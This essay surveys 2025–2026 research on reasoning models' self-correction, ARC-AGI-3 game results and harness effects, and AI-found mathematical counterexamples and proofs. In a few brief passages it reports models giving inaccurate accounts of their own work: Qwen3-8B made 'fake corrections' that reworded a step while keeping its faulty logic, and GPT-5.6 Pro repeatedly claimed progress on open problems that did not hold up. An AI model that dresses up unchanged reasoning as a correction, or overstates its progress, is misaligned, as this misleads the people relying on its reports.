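Reasoning models check their work without being told to, but most checks after a first answer don't change it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 3,427 solutions from each model. The models ranged from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and included DeepSeek-R1-0528, gpt-oss-20b, Magistral-Small and Qwen3-8B. Another language model marked each place where a solution reached a possible final answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct.

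In over 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next, the models confirmed the earlier answer, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, they changed a wrong answer to a right one in fewer than 2% of passages. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17% to 48% of their tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

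The 2% figure understates how well the models correct errors, because it includes checks on right answers, which have nothing to correct. *FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first solution in a model's working with the alternatives it explored afterwards, on AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions. Its figures imply that the later solutions corrected between 1% and 8% of wrong first solutions, depending on the model and test. That rate is still very low, and the later solutions changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than they changed a wrong answer to a right one.

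In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at what the corrections changed. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five of its wrong first answers, and all five corrections were to formatting. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none and changed three correct answers to wrong ones. Most of the checks that the models made after their first answers just repeated the earlier reasoning.

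Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off the working after the first wrong answer and used instructions and examples to get the model to look for the cause of the failure, consider alternatives and change its strategy. The models reached the right answer in 43 cases. This suggests that their usual checks were shallower than they needed to be, although they might have got some of the 43 right on any fresh attempt. The researchers also chose only wrong answers, so the test could not show whether the same prompting would lead models to abandon right ones.

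Reflection may still be useful in training. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions cut off after between one and six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that solutions with more reflection expose a model to several routes to the same answer.

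### Changing course halfway

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for moments when a model abandons one approach and adopts another. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and an 8-billion-weight Llama model using DeepSeek's form of reinforcement learning. They then collected over a million solutions to cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free one of them. GPT-4o judged whether each solution contained a change of approach.

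Such changes appeared in 6.3% of solutions. The smallest model's solutions were right 2.6% of the time with a change and 16.4% without. These combined figures greatly exaggerate the difference, because about five-sixths of the model's changes occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a change. In mathematics, 14% of solutions with a change were right, compared with 33% of those without. In crosswords, the figures were 20% and 10%, but this advantage was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for differences between clues.

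Comparing solutions to the same mathematics problem reduced the gap from 18 points to about 8, so much of the gap arose because models change course more often on hard problems. Models are also more likely to abandon an approach that has already gone wrong, so the remaining gap isn't evidence that changing course does harm.

The results are stronger evidence against the idea that these changes explain why training works, because the changes were rare and didn't become more useful as training went on. But the researchers trained their models for at most 1,000 steps, and in DeepSeek's much longer run "wait" was still almost absent at that stage. They also tested DeepSeek-R1, but under their conditions it solved only about half of a mathematics benchmark on which DeepSeek reports 97.3%. Those results are therefore weak evidence of how the model normally behaves.

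Forcing a model to reconsider worked better than waiting for it to do so unprompted. When the researchers added "Wait, we need to reconsider" and had the smallest model try again, its mathematics score rose from 32% to 41%. The model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers but also changed about 23% of its right answers to wrong ones. The score rose only because the model had started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

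### Before and after an answer

The results conflict less once we separate errors that a model catches during its working from errors that reach its first answer. Chen and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 catching an error while solving a geometry problem that came with code for drawing the diagram. Using the coordinates in the code, it calculated that the whole triangle had an area of 81, but the problem gave one part of it an area of 288. The model worked out that the coordinates were only for drawing and started again. A study that compares first and final answers would not count this as a correction, because the model fixed the mistake before giving its first answer.

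Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, examined such checks on intermediate results in four open reasoning models. Most were also redundant. For Qwen3-8B, 85% to 95% only confirmed the earlier step. The other 5% to 15% found an error, and a long solution contains many checks. If a solution has 120 steps, a third of them are reflections and half of those are checks, which is roughly in line with the study's figures, the model makes 20 checks and corrects between one and three mistakes.

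Correcting even a few errors early can greatly improve a model's chance of completing a long solution correctly. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but corrects two-thirds of its errors before they spread, its chance of finishing a 100-step problem correctly rises from about 37% to about 72%. Correcting errors as it works could therefore help a model solve longer problems, even if its individual steps are no more reliable.

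Late checks find fewer errors because the remaining errors are ones that earlier checks missed. This also explains why Tsui's models corrected so many planted errors and so few of their own, since planted errors include many that a model would normally have caught.

Errors may also become harder to correct once later reasoning depends on them. Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error early in its working. When the prompt came during the first solution, the model truly corrected the error 67.1% of the time. When it came during a later solution, the model did so under 5% of the time. It refused to correct the error in 31.1% of cases, and in 64.2% it made what the researchers call a fake correction, changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic. The experiment covers only one small model, and because the prompt told the model about the error,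 it tests how well the model repairs errors but not how well it detects them.

### Going back to the first wrong step

If earlier errors make later reasoning worse, a model should do better by deleting everything from the first wrong step onwards than by adding more text. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called Thought-ICS that does this. The model writes one complete step at a time. If its answer is judged wrong, it looks through the numbered steps for the first mistake, and the software deletes that step and everything after it. The model then continues from the remaining steps.

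The tests covered eight models, with 3 to 120 billion weights, and six sets of mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, Thought-ICS improved on ordinary step-by-step answers by 20% to 40%. The models went back far enough to remove the first error in 60% to 80% of cases, compared with 30% to 45% when they had written their working as continuous text. Restarting from error-free steps made a correct answer two to four times as likely as restarting from steps that still contained a mistake. Three other language models judged where the first error was, and all three agreed only 51% of the time, so these shares are approximate.

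Without outside labels, the method initially did harm. The models changed 10.9% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.2% of their wrong ones, mainly because they kept rejecting right answers. Samanta and colleagues added a safeguard that restores the original answer if a model can't find the error it reported or runs out of attempts. With this rule, the method produced a net gain and beat two older prompting methods for all but the smallest model. So these models were fairly good at finding the error in a solution known to be wrong, but much worse at judging whether a solution was wrong.

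### Unfamiliar kinds of error

The habit of checking seems to transfer easily between subjects. Over 98% of the examples in Tsui's small training set were not about mathematics, yet the blind spot shrank on mathematical problems. Kumar and colleagues used SCoRe to train another Gemini model on one set of short programming tasks and tested it on a different set. Its accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. But the two sets are very similar, and Tsui's problems contained ordinary mistakes that the model could often already recognise.

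Recognising errors transfers less reliably. Imitation training raised the same Gemini model's score on repairing an older model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's. But the Gemini model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it revised its own programs. It had learned to correct another model's errors but not its own, even though the tasks were of the same kind. Reconsidering also barely helped on the Rush Hour puzzles, where accuracy stayed below 0.04%, probably because a model that can't work out a legal solution has little basis for judging which move was wrong.

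None of these experiments planted a type of error that was missing from the model's training, such as misapplying a rule invented for the test. They therefore support the limited claim that models can learn a general habit of re-examining their work, which helps when they already know enough to recognise the mistake. That goes beyond repeating stored corrections, but it doesn't show that models can recognise unfamiliar kinds of mistake.

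The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so their correction rates are a poor guide to those of the strongest systems of late 2026. Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a reasoning model newer than DeepSeek-R1. Its solutions were more likely to be right when a larger share of their steps checked earlier work, which was not true of the older models. It still rarely tried to explain why an attempt had failed.

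## Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 hand-made video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a picture and has a few buttons, but gets no instructions, rules or stated goal. It has to find out what the buttons do, guess what completes a level, and notice when the guess was wrong. Tests of pattern continuation usually provide examples, and tests of self-correction often include a request to check, but ARC-AGI-3 provides neither.

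The foundation describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each picture is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The games draw on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity, and avoid words, numbers and recognisable pictures. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

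The designers kept the games distinct by checking whether one program could solve two of them and be at most half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. Each game's rules are therefore a new combination of familiar parts. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it. Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the other 110 hidden and uses 55 of them (the "semi-private" set) to test commercial models and 55 for a competition.

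A model's score on each level it completes depends on how many moves it needed:

level score = (human moves / model's moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15

"Human moves" is the number used by the median player who completed the level. A model that takes 100 moves where people take 10 scores 1%, and one that takes twice as many moves as people scores 25%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first of six levels, in the same number of moves as people, scores about 4.8% for the game. Most people wouldn't score 100% either. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

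### One game, from guess to correction

In LS20, one of the public games, the player has to reach a goal. The goal opens only when the "key", a figure in the lower left corner, matches the figure at the goal in shape, colour and orientation. Some floor tiles change the key; a white plus, for example, rotates it. The player has to discover all of these rules.

Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, followed an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, through the game. After its 17th move, the model noticed a flash and wrongly concluded that it had collected the plus. The plus had turned the key, and the flash signalled that the key now matched the goal. The model then walked to the goal in seven moves. Entering the goal couldn't reveal the mistake, because the model would have expected it to open under either explanation. Several replies later, the model corrected itself,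 writing that "the plus was NEVER collected".

At the same point, one human player instead stepped on the plus again, two moves after the key first matched. This turned the key and undid the match. It used extra moves but let the player see again what the plus does. Nine of 18 human players turned the key again before entering the goal, as did the model in one of its four plays in that set. Four plays are too few to establish a difference.

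The third level adds a tile that changes the key's colour. In four other recorded plays, the model named the new tile straight away, but in three of them it walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. In all seven human recordings, the player used the colour tile first. In one of its plays, the model also measured the bar that shows how many moves remain. Eight of its 17 measurements fitted a rule of four cells per move and three contradicted it. The model used the rule anyway to plan 45 moves, but the game ended after 22.

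### What went wrong in May

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. To find out why, ARC Prize examined 160 plays and the models' reasoning, mostly with coding agents whose findings a person then checked. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the models most often identified what a button did but not what it was for. In a game called CD82, Opus had found by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture.

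The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated LS20 as Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and ball. In AR25, a game about mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect but then mistook the game for Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. These errors shifted towards familiar answers, which is close to what we'd expect from a model that interpolates.

Completing a level could make a wrong hypothesis harder to drop. In KA59, Opus worked from the wrong hypothesis that a click teleported its character, but the first level was forgiving enough that it still finished in 37 moves. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus settled on clicking each target to fill it and never recovered. GPT-5.5 was more likely than Opus to mention the right idea, but it kept proposing alternatives and didn't commit to any of them.

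Such replays are better evidence of how a model goes wrong than of what it can't do. Aioanei and colleagues restored the board and the conversation at four points in games that their Qwen model had gone on to fail, then let the model continue ten times from each point. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts without help.

### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's *Results* and the foundation's reports on individual models show how quickly scores on the hidden games rose during 2026.

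| Date | Model | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness that keeps its reasoning | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
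| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

A harness is the software around a model that controls its input, its memory and which tools it can use. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models when it got its perfect score.

Many smaller models still do badly. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.55% on the games in November, though it solves 81.7% of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of static grid puzzles. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on those puzzles and 7.78% on the games in the same month. A model that can infer a rule from supplied examples evidently won't always succeed when it has to gather the examples itself, although part of the gap between GPT-5.6's two scores came from its harness.

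### Astra's notes and its economy of moves

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned the games into compact symbolic rules. In the game S5I5, one of its notes read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing two mechanisms, which it identified by colour number. Other notes recorded the coordinates of controls, or where the player stood, which way it faced and whether it was carrying anything.

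The foundation also tested Astra in a harness that let it run code. In TU93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Astra thus extended its account of the game as new mechanics appeared, which Opus 4.7 had failed to do in KA59. It described the unfamiliar rules in familiar notation from algebra and programming, much as GPT-4 turned a shuffled alphabet into numbered positions.

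Astra, run at maximum effort with the harness that keeps its reasoning, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The comparison somewhat favours Astra, because the human testers earned a fixed fee per session plus $5 for each game they completed, so they had a reason to finish quickly but none to save moves. Astra could also think at length before each move, at a cost of about $315 per game, compared with roughly $13 for a person's attempt.

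### The same weights with a different memory

Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% with the same weights but different harnesses. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to reinterpret the game each time from only a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

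OpenAI had an obvious interest in showing that its model was better than its official score, but the foundation's own tests of Astra found an even larger gap between harnesses. Astra scored at least 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at every level of reasoning effort, compared with between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness. The 96.7% came from runs with effort set to "none", when Astra presumably had little private reasoning to keep, so the adapter may also have helped by giving it a better record of the game.

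The effect is so large because a model's weights don't change during a game. Anything it learns about the rules has to be in the text it can still see, or in reasoning that the harness preserves. If the harness deletes the evidence for a rule but keeps a note stating it, the model has little basis for revising the rule later. This may explain some of the stubbornness that the foundation saw in May. As with the blind spot for a model's own errors, the surrounding text can keep a model from using an ability that its weights already support.

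GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.78% in July and Astra's 99.9% in September are not directly comparable, because both the model and the harness changed. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.78% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. The Next Web's September article on Astra's two scores, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), is right that the harness matters, but its headline goes too far. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no information about how any particular game works, so Astra still had to discover the rules.

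A harness built for these games may contain people's own knowledge of the games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without a special harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings available to every user but rules out harnesses made for the test.

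### Checking rules against the record

Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues, makes the model test each rule it proposes against everything that has happened in the game. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, describe how it works:

1. The software saves every board, move and result in a record that the model can add to but not alter.
2. The model writes its current hypothesis as a Python program that predicts what each move will do.
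3. The software runs the program on all the recorded moves and reports any prediction that doesn't match.
4. Once the program reproduces the whole history, the model can use it to search for a plan. If the real game then departs from a prediction, the harness cancels the remaining moves.

In LS20, for example, a program that treated the plus as something to collect would predict that it disappears. The record would show the plus still on the floor, and the model would have to revise the rule. This is correction with external feedback, because the game provides evidence that intrinsic self-correction lacks. But if two rules fit every past move, the record can't distinguish them, and the model has to find a move for which they predict different results.

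Schema scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to an announcement quoted by the forum commenter westurner. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the same games with the official harness. Lehmann and colleagues point out that Schema's developers used a stronger model or setting to rerun the games that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

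It isn't clear how much of Schema's success comes from testing rules. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared four versions of another coding agent on the public games. The version that checked its program against the recorded history came first with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at both effort settings tested. However, its lead was sometimes narrow, and it used much more computation. With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, a version that only had to describe the rules in words completed every level, using 41% fewer moves than people. It could still run code and keep files, so ordinary tools and lasting memory may explain much of the improvement over the official harness.

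A program can also predict every move correctly without identifying the goal. Lehmann and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 play the public games with different ways of building such programs. When the software triggered a repair after every failed prediction, the programs became much more accurate, but the score was 83.07, compared with 88.49 when the model decided when to ask for a program. These were single runs. With the newest models, every approach averaged at least 98.68, so scores on the public games no longer distinguish the approaches.

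Training a model to check more can make it play worse. Aioanei and colleagues trained their Qwen model only on examples that contained a check, so it had no chance to learn when to skip one. Among replies that defined a rule in code, the share that tested the rule against the record rose from 18% to 82% after training. But on 30 games kept out of training, the model completed 55 levels, down from 141 under the same time limit. Its replies also became more than three times as long, so the checks themselves may not have caused the decline.

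In a separate experiment, the researchers stopped the model at points where it was about to misread evidence it already had. Telling it the fact it had missed helped, but advising it to check didn't. In one game, its next move matched a successful play in 11 of 16 attempts after it was given the fact, and in 1 of 16 after the advice.

### Similar games and fixed rules

A model might do well because its developers trained it on many similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something similar may have happened with the earlier static puzzles, because Gemini 3, while solving one, used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. A developer could have a model invent thousands of games, play them and learn from its successes. The hidden games would then be new examples of a familiar kind of game.

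The Decoder raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 did no better than Kimi K3 and Fable 5, within the margin of error. That suggests its gain on ARC-AGI-3 may have been partly specific to that format, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic trained on such games.

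Without access to the training data, outsiders can't settle whether Astra's score depended on having trained on similar games. However, its score rose by 37 points when the harness let it keep what it learned while playing. This is some evidence against simple recall, because Astra should have needed that information less if it had already known how the hidden games worked. Practice on similar games could still have taught it how to explore them efficiently, so its low number of moves is weaker evidence of general ability than it seems.

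Results on the public games deserve less weight. They are easier than the hidden ones, and the foundation has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Rodionov notes that GPT-5.6 Sol came out after these games did, so he claims only that it has mastered the public set. The results for Schema and Tycho have the same limitation. Astra's 99.9% avoids it because that score comes from the semi-private games, which the foundation deliberately made different from the public ones. There is a small risk that the semi-private games have leaked, since the foundation has to send them to the companies' servers to test a model.

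The games are also unusually well suited to correcting mistakes. Lehmann and colleagues describe them as deterministic machines, in which the current state and the player's move determine the next state. A single failed prediction therefore proves that something in the model's account of the game is wrong. In a setting with chance events or other people, a failed prediction might be bad luck, and a model would need many observations to tell whether its account was wrong. Each game also has fixed rules and a definite way to win.

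ARC Prize makes a similar point about the games' narrow scope. It calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization", but says it is not claiming that Astra has general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

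## Proofs of theorems that nobody had proved

When a model solves a problem that mathematicians had left open, it can't have copied the solution from its training data, because nobody had written one down. In July 2026, shortly after a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that the question was mistaken, since nobody had found a counterexample. Its training data evidently pointed to the wrong answer. The methods behind a new proof may still be in the training data, so we need to examine each result to tell how far the model went beyond what it had read.

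A problem listed as open may already have a forgotten solution. AI systems have been working through a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reports that many of the early "solutions" already existed in the literature, but that models had since solved several of the problems themselves. An overlooked solution is much less likely for a famous problem that specialists have followed for decades.

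### Unit distances

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A finer grid does better. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point in a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns all of those into unit distances, which gives about 8n pairs. By choosing better numbers than 65 as the grid grows, Erdős reached

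n^(1 + C / log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep it above a fixed positive number. The best upper limit, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It showed that some arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, have at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances, where δ is fixed and greater than zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a shorter version of the proof, which works roughly like this:

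1. Treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Then replace them with a richer number system in which each number has f different complex coordinates.
2. Collect the numbers whose coordinates all lie within a distance R of zero. Separately, find a large set U of numbers whose coordinates all have size exactly 1.
3. Adding a member of U to a collected number moves every coordinate by exactly one unit, and the result is usually still in the collection. Plotting only the first coordinate of each number therefore gives points in the plane with many unit distances.
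4. Let f grow. The number of points is at most A^f, and twice the number of unit distances is at least B^f, where A and B don't depend on f and B is larger than A. The number of unit distances is then at least half of

(number of points)^(log B / log A)

and the exponent is a fixed number above 1. In the shortened proof it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but the mathematician Will Sawin raised the excess to 0.014.

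Most of the ideas in the proof were already known. Number theorists knew how to build infinite sequences of ever larger number systems whose numbers stay densely packed enough for step 4, and had used them to design error-correcting codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used an argument much like the one that produces U. The new idea was to let f grow without limit in a problem about the plane.

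That idea is harder to find than it sounds. Sawin explains that if you fix a number system and take more and more points from it, you get Erdős's bound whichever system you choose, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of systems. Another of the mathematicians, Jacob Tsimerman, had looked for a counterexample using number systems with a limited number of coordinates and didn't find one. He had thought of letting the number of coordinates grow, but it seemed intimidating and such attempts often fail.

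The model's written reasoning suggests that it was not simply following expert opinion. Arul Shankar, who also contributed to the *Remarks*, reports that the model spent most of this reasoning trying to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed. It went quickly through many ideas, then pursued the crucial one methodically. At one point it wrote that an enormous number of coordinates might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". The small models in the OMEGA tests, by contrast, mostly failed when a problem needed a different strategy from the one they had practised.

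Mathematicians disagree about how original the proof was. Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". A column for the Mathematical Association of America attributes the success to assuming that Erdős was wrong and applying known approaches until one worked. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the proof could have found a counterexample in about the same amount of time if somebody had assembled them to look for one. We can't check her claim, but it fits with how familiar the parts of the proof were. I would call the proof an unusually difficult recombination of known ideas, since Tsimerman knew much of the relevant mathematics and still didn't find it.

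### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of n complex numbers into another list of n, with each output given by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, nearby inputs have different outputs. The conjecture was that distant inputs must then have different outputs too, so the map can be reversed.

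Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample with the model Claude Fable 5. His casual post on X gave Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. Writing p for 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

- p³z + y²p(3p + 1)
- y + 3xp²z + 3xy²(3p + 1)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map can't be reversed. Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the third output coordinate for the second input is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

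Checking the map is much easier than finding it. Three general polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. For their Jacobian determinant to be constant, the coefficients of its 1,329 non-constant terms must all be zero. Terence Tao makes a similar count in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) and concludes that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

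Tao also explains why the map works, using only polynomial multiplication. Multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, any of which could have been L, so three different pairs (L, Q) give the same cubic. But if L and Q have no root in common, a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and you can still tell which root came from L. Multiplication is therefore reversible near any such pair but not overall, as a counterexample requires.

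The remaining difficulty is that the inputs have to form ordinary three-dimensional space, while the pairs form a more complicated shape. Fixing one coefficient of the cubic and one quantity that measures whether L and Q share a root leaves a slice of that shape with the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for it.

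So the ingredients were again old, and in this case elementary, but the map was new. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions. We know less about how Fable found the map, because mathematicians worked out the geometric explanation afterwards and Fable may have taken another route. People also played a part. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), who confirmed the map with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. The result is excellent evidence that the model didn't recall its answer, but weaker evidence about how it reasoned.

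### Why so many counterexamples

Each result disproved a conjecture. By August, OpenAI had announced solutions to ten more major problems, and the two best known also involved constructing something: a "non-sofic" group, and colourings that avoid single-coloured triangles in larger networks than many people had thought possible. Gowers (2026) asks in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* whether models are especially good at finding counterexamples.

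He rejects the simplest explanation, that models are good at proving statements of the form "there exists". Vinogradov's theorem can be written as "there exists a number N such that every odd number above N is a sum of three primes", but nobody would call it an example. The hard part is finding the primes, and N is almost incidental. Ordinary proofs also depend on finding things, such as an intermediate property that links the assumptions to the conclusion. Whether an object counts as a counterexample or an example depends on what people expected. Few experts firmly believed that all groups were sofic, so the new group contradicted few firm beliefs.

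Gowers suggests that models instead benefit from knowing a huge amount of mathematics and being able to make many failed attempts. These advantages help more with some ways of finding examples than with others. Trying standard examples or picking an object at random takes knowledge and repeated attempts. Other methods start with a vague object and gradually work out what properties it needs, which requires a sense of whether the work is making progress. Gowers calls this sense "nose" and thinks models have less of it than good mathematicians. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often claimed to have reduced his question to a narrower one. These claims sounded promising at first, but no longer did after five of them had led to no progress.

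In the *Remarks*, he describes a way to measure the difficulty of a proof that makes this more precise. Suppose an expert needs k bits of hints and then time t to finish the proof. An expert without the hints could try every possible set of them, so the difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

Ten bits allow 1,024 sets of hints and thirty bits allow over a billion, so a fast system that keeps trying possibilities can manage with fewer hints than a person. Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needed only a few short hints, beginning with "look for a counterexample". He suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated earlier proof about distances between points would have needed many more.

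The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Experts often find a solution less surprising after reading it, but this may be hindsight. Shankar's description of a model that recognised the crucial idea and stuck with it sounds like "nose". Gowers himself saw no obvious sign in the model's reasoning that it searched less efficiently than people do. He suggests testing weaker models, without access to much of the literature, on a carefully designed set of problems.

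The pattern he set out to explain has also become less clear since August. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a simple formula. The hypothesis covers every non-trivial zero of a particular function, so no single example could have proved it. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This result also isn't a construction, since it shows that something can't be done.

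### Many attempts and a checker

If a model can try thousands of proofs and a checker picks out the valid one, the checker might seem to deserve much of the credit. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. A good checker can therefore make a rare success dependable, but it can't help if the chance is practically zero. For example, a program that filled in the 360 coefficients of a Jacobian map at random, with only ten values for each, would be choosing from 10³⁶⁰ possible maps. The model's own ability or its users' guidance must raise the odds enough to make repeated attempts worthwhile.

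The unit distance proof shows little sign of outside filtering during the search. OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose model, without added software to guide it through proof strategies. According to Alon and colleagues, it produced the mathematics in one go, and people used another AI tool to improve the presentation. The model must have discarded its bad ideas itself, which is intrinsic self-correction on a problem whose solution nobody knew.

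People did filter the results afterwards. OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős problems, and the public heard about the one it solved. Wood points out that a published success doesn't show how often AI systems have claimed a proof and been wrong. The result is therefore poor evidence of the model's reliability. It is still good evidence that the model can sometimes produce such a proof, because selecting from a few hundred outputs can't create a valid argument that none of them contains.

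A model can get external feedback while it works by writing its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A program then confirms that every step follows from the rules or reports the step that fails. Goldberg (2026), in *Mathematics and AI*, describes prompts that simply name a problem, tell the model to keep trying and ask for a Lean certificate. With some of these prompts, models have solved difficult problems, including ones she had tried to solve herself.

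Checking each step of a proof helps a model far more than checking only the finished proof. Suppose a proof has 20 parts and a model gets each right one time in ten. It would get all 20 right once in 10²⁰ attempts. If a checker lets it keep each part as soon as it is correct, it needs about 200 attempts at individual parts. However, the model or its user has to divide the proof into suitable parts, and a poor division could make every part impossible to prove.

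The proof of the Riemann hypothesis could hardly have been written without a checker. It runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and a model that made one mistake in every million lines would have about one chance in 36 million of writing it all without error. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers within a day of the announcement. But a checker only confirms that the formal statement has been proved. *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026) stresses that a person must still make sure the statement means what everyone thinks it means.

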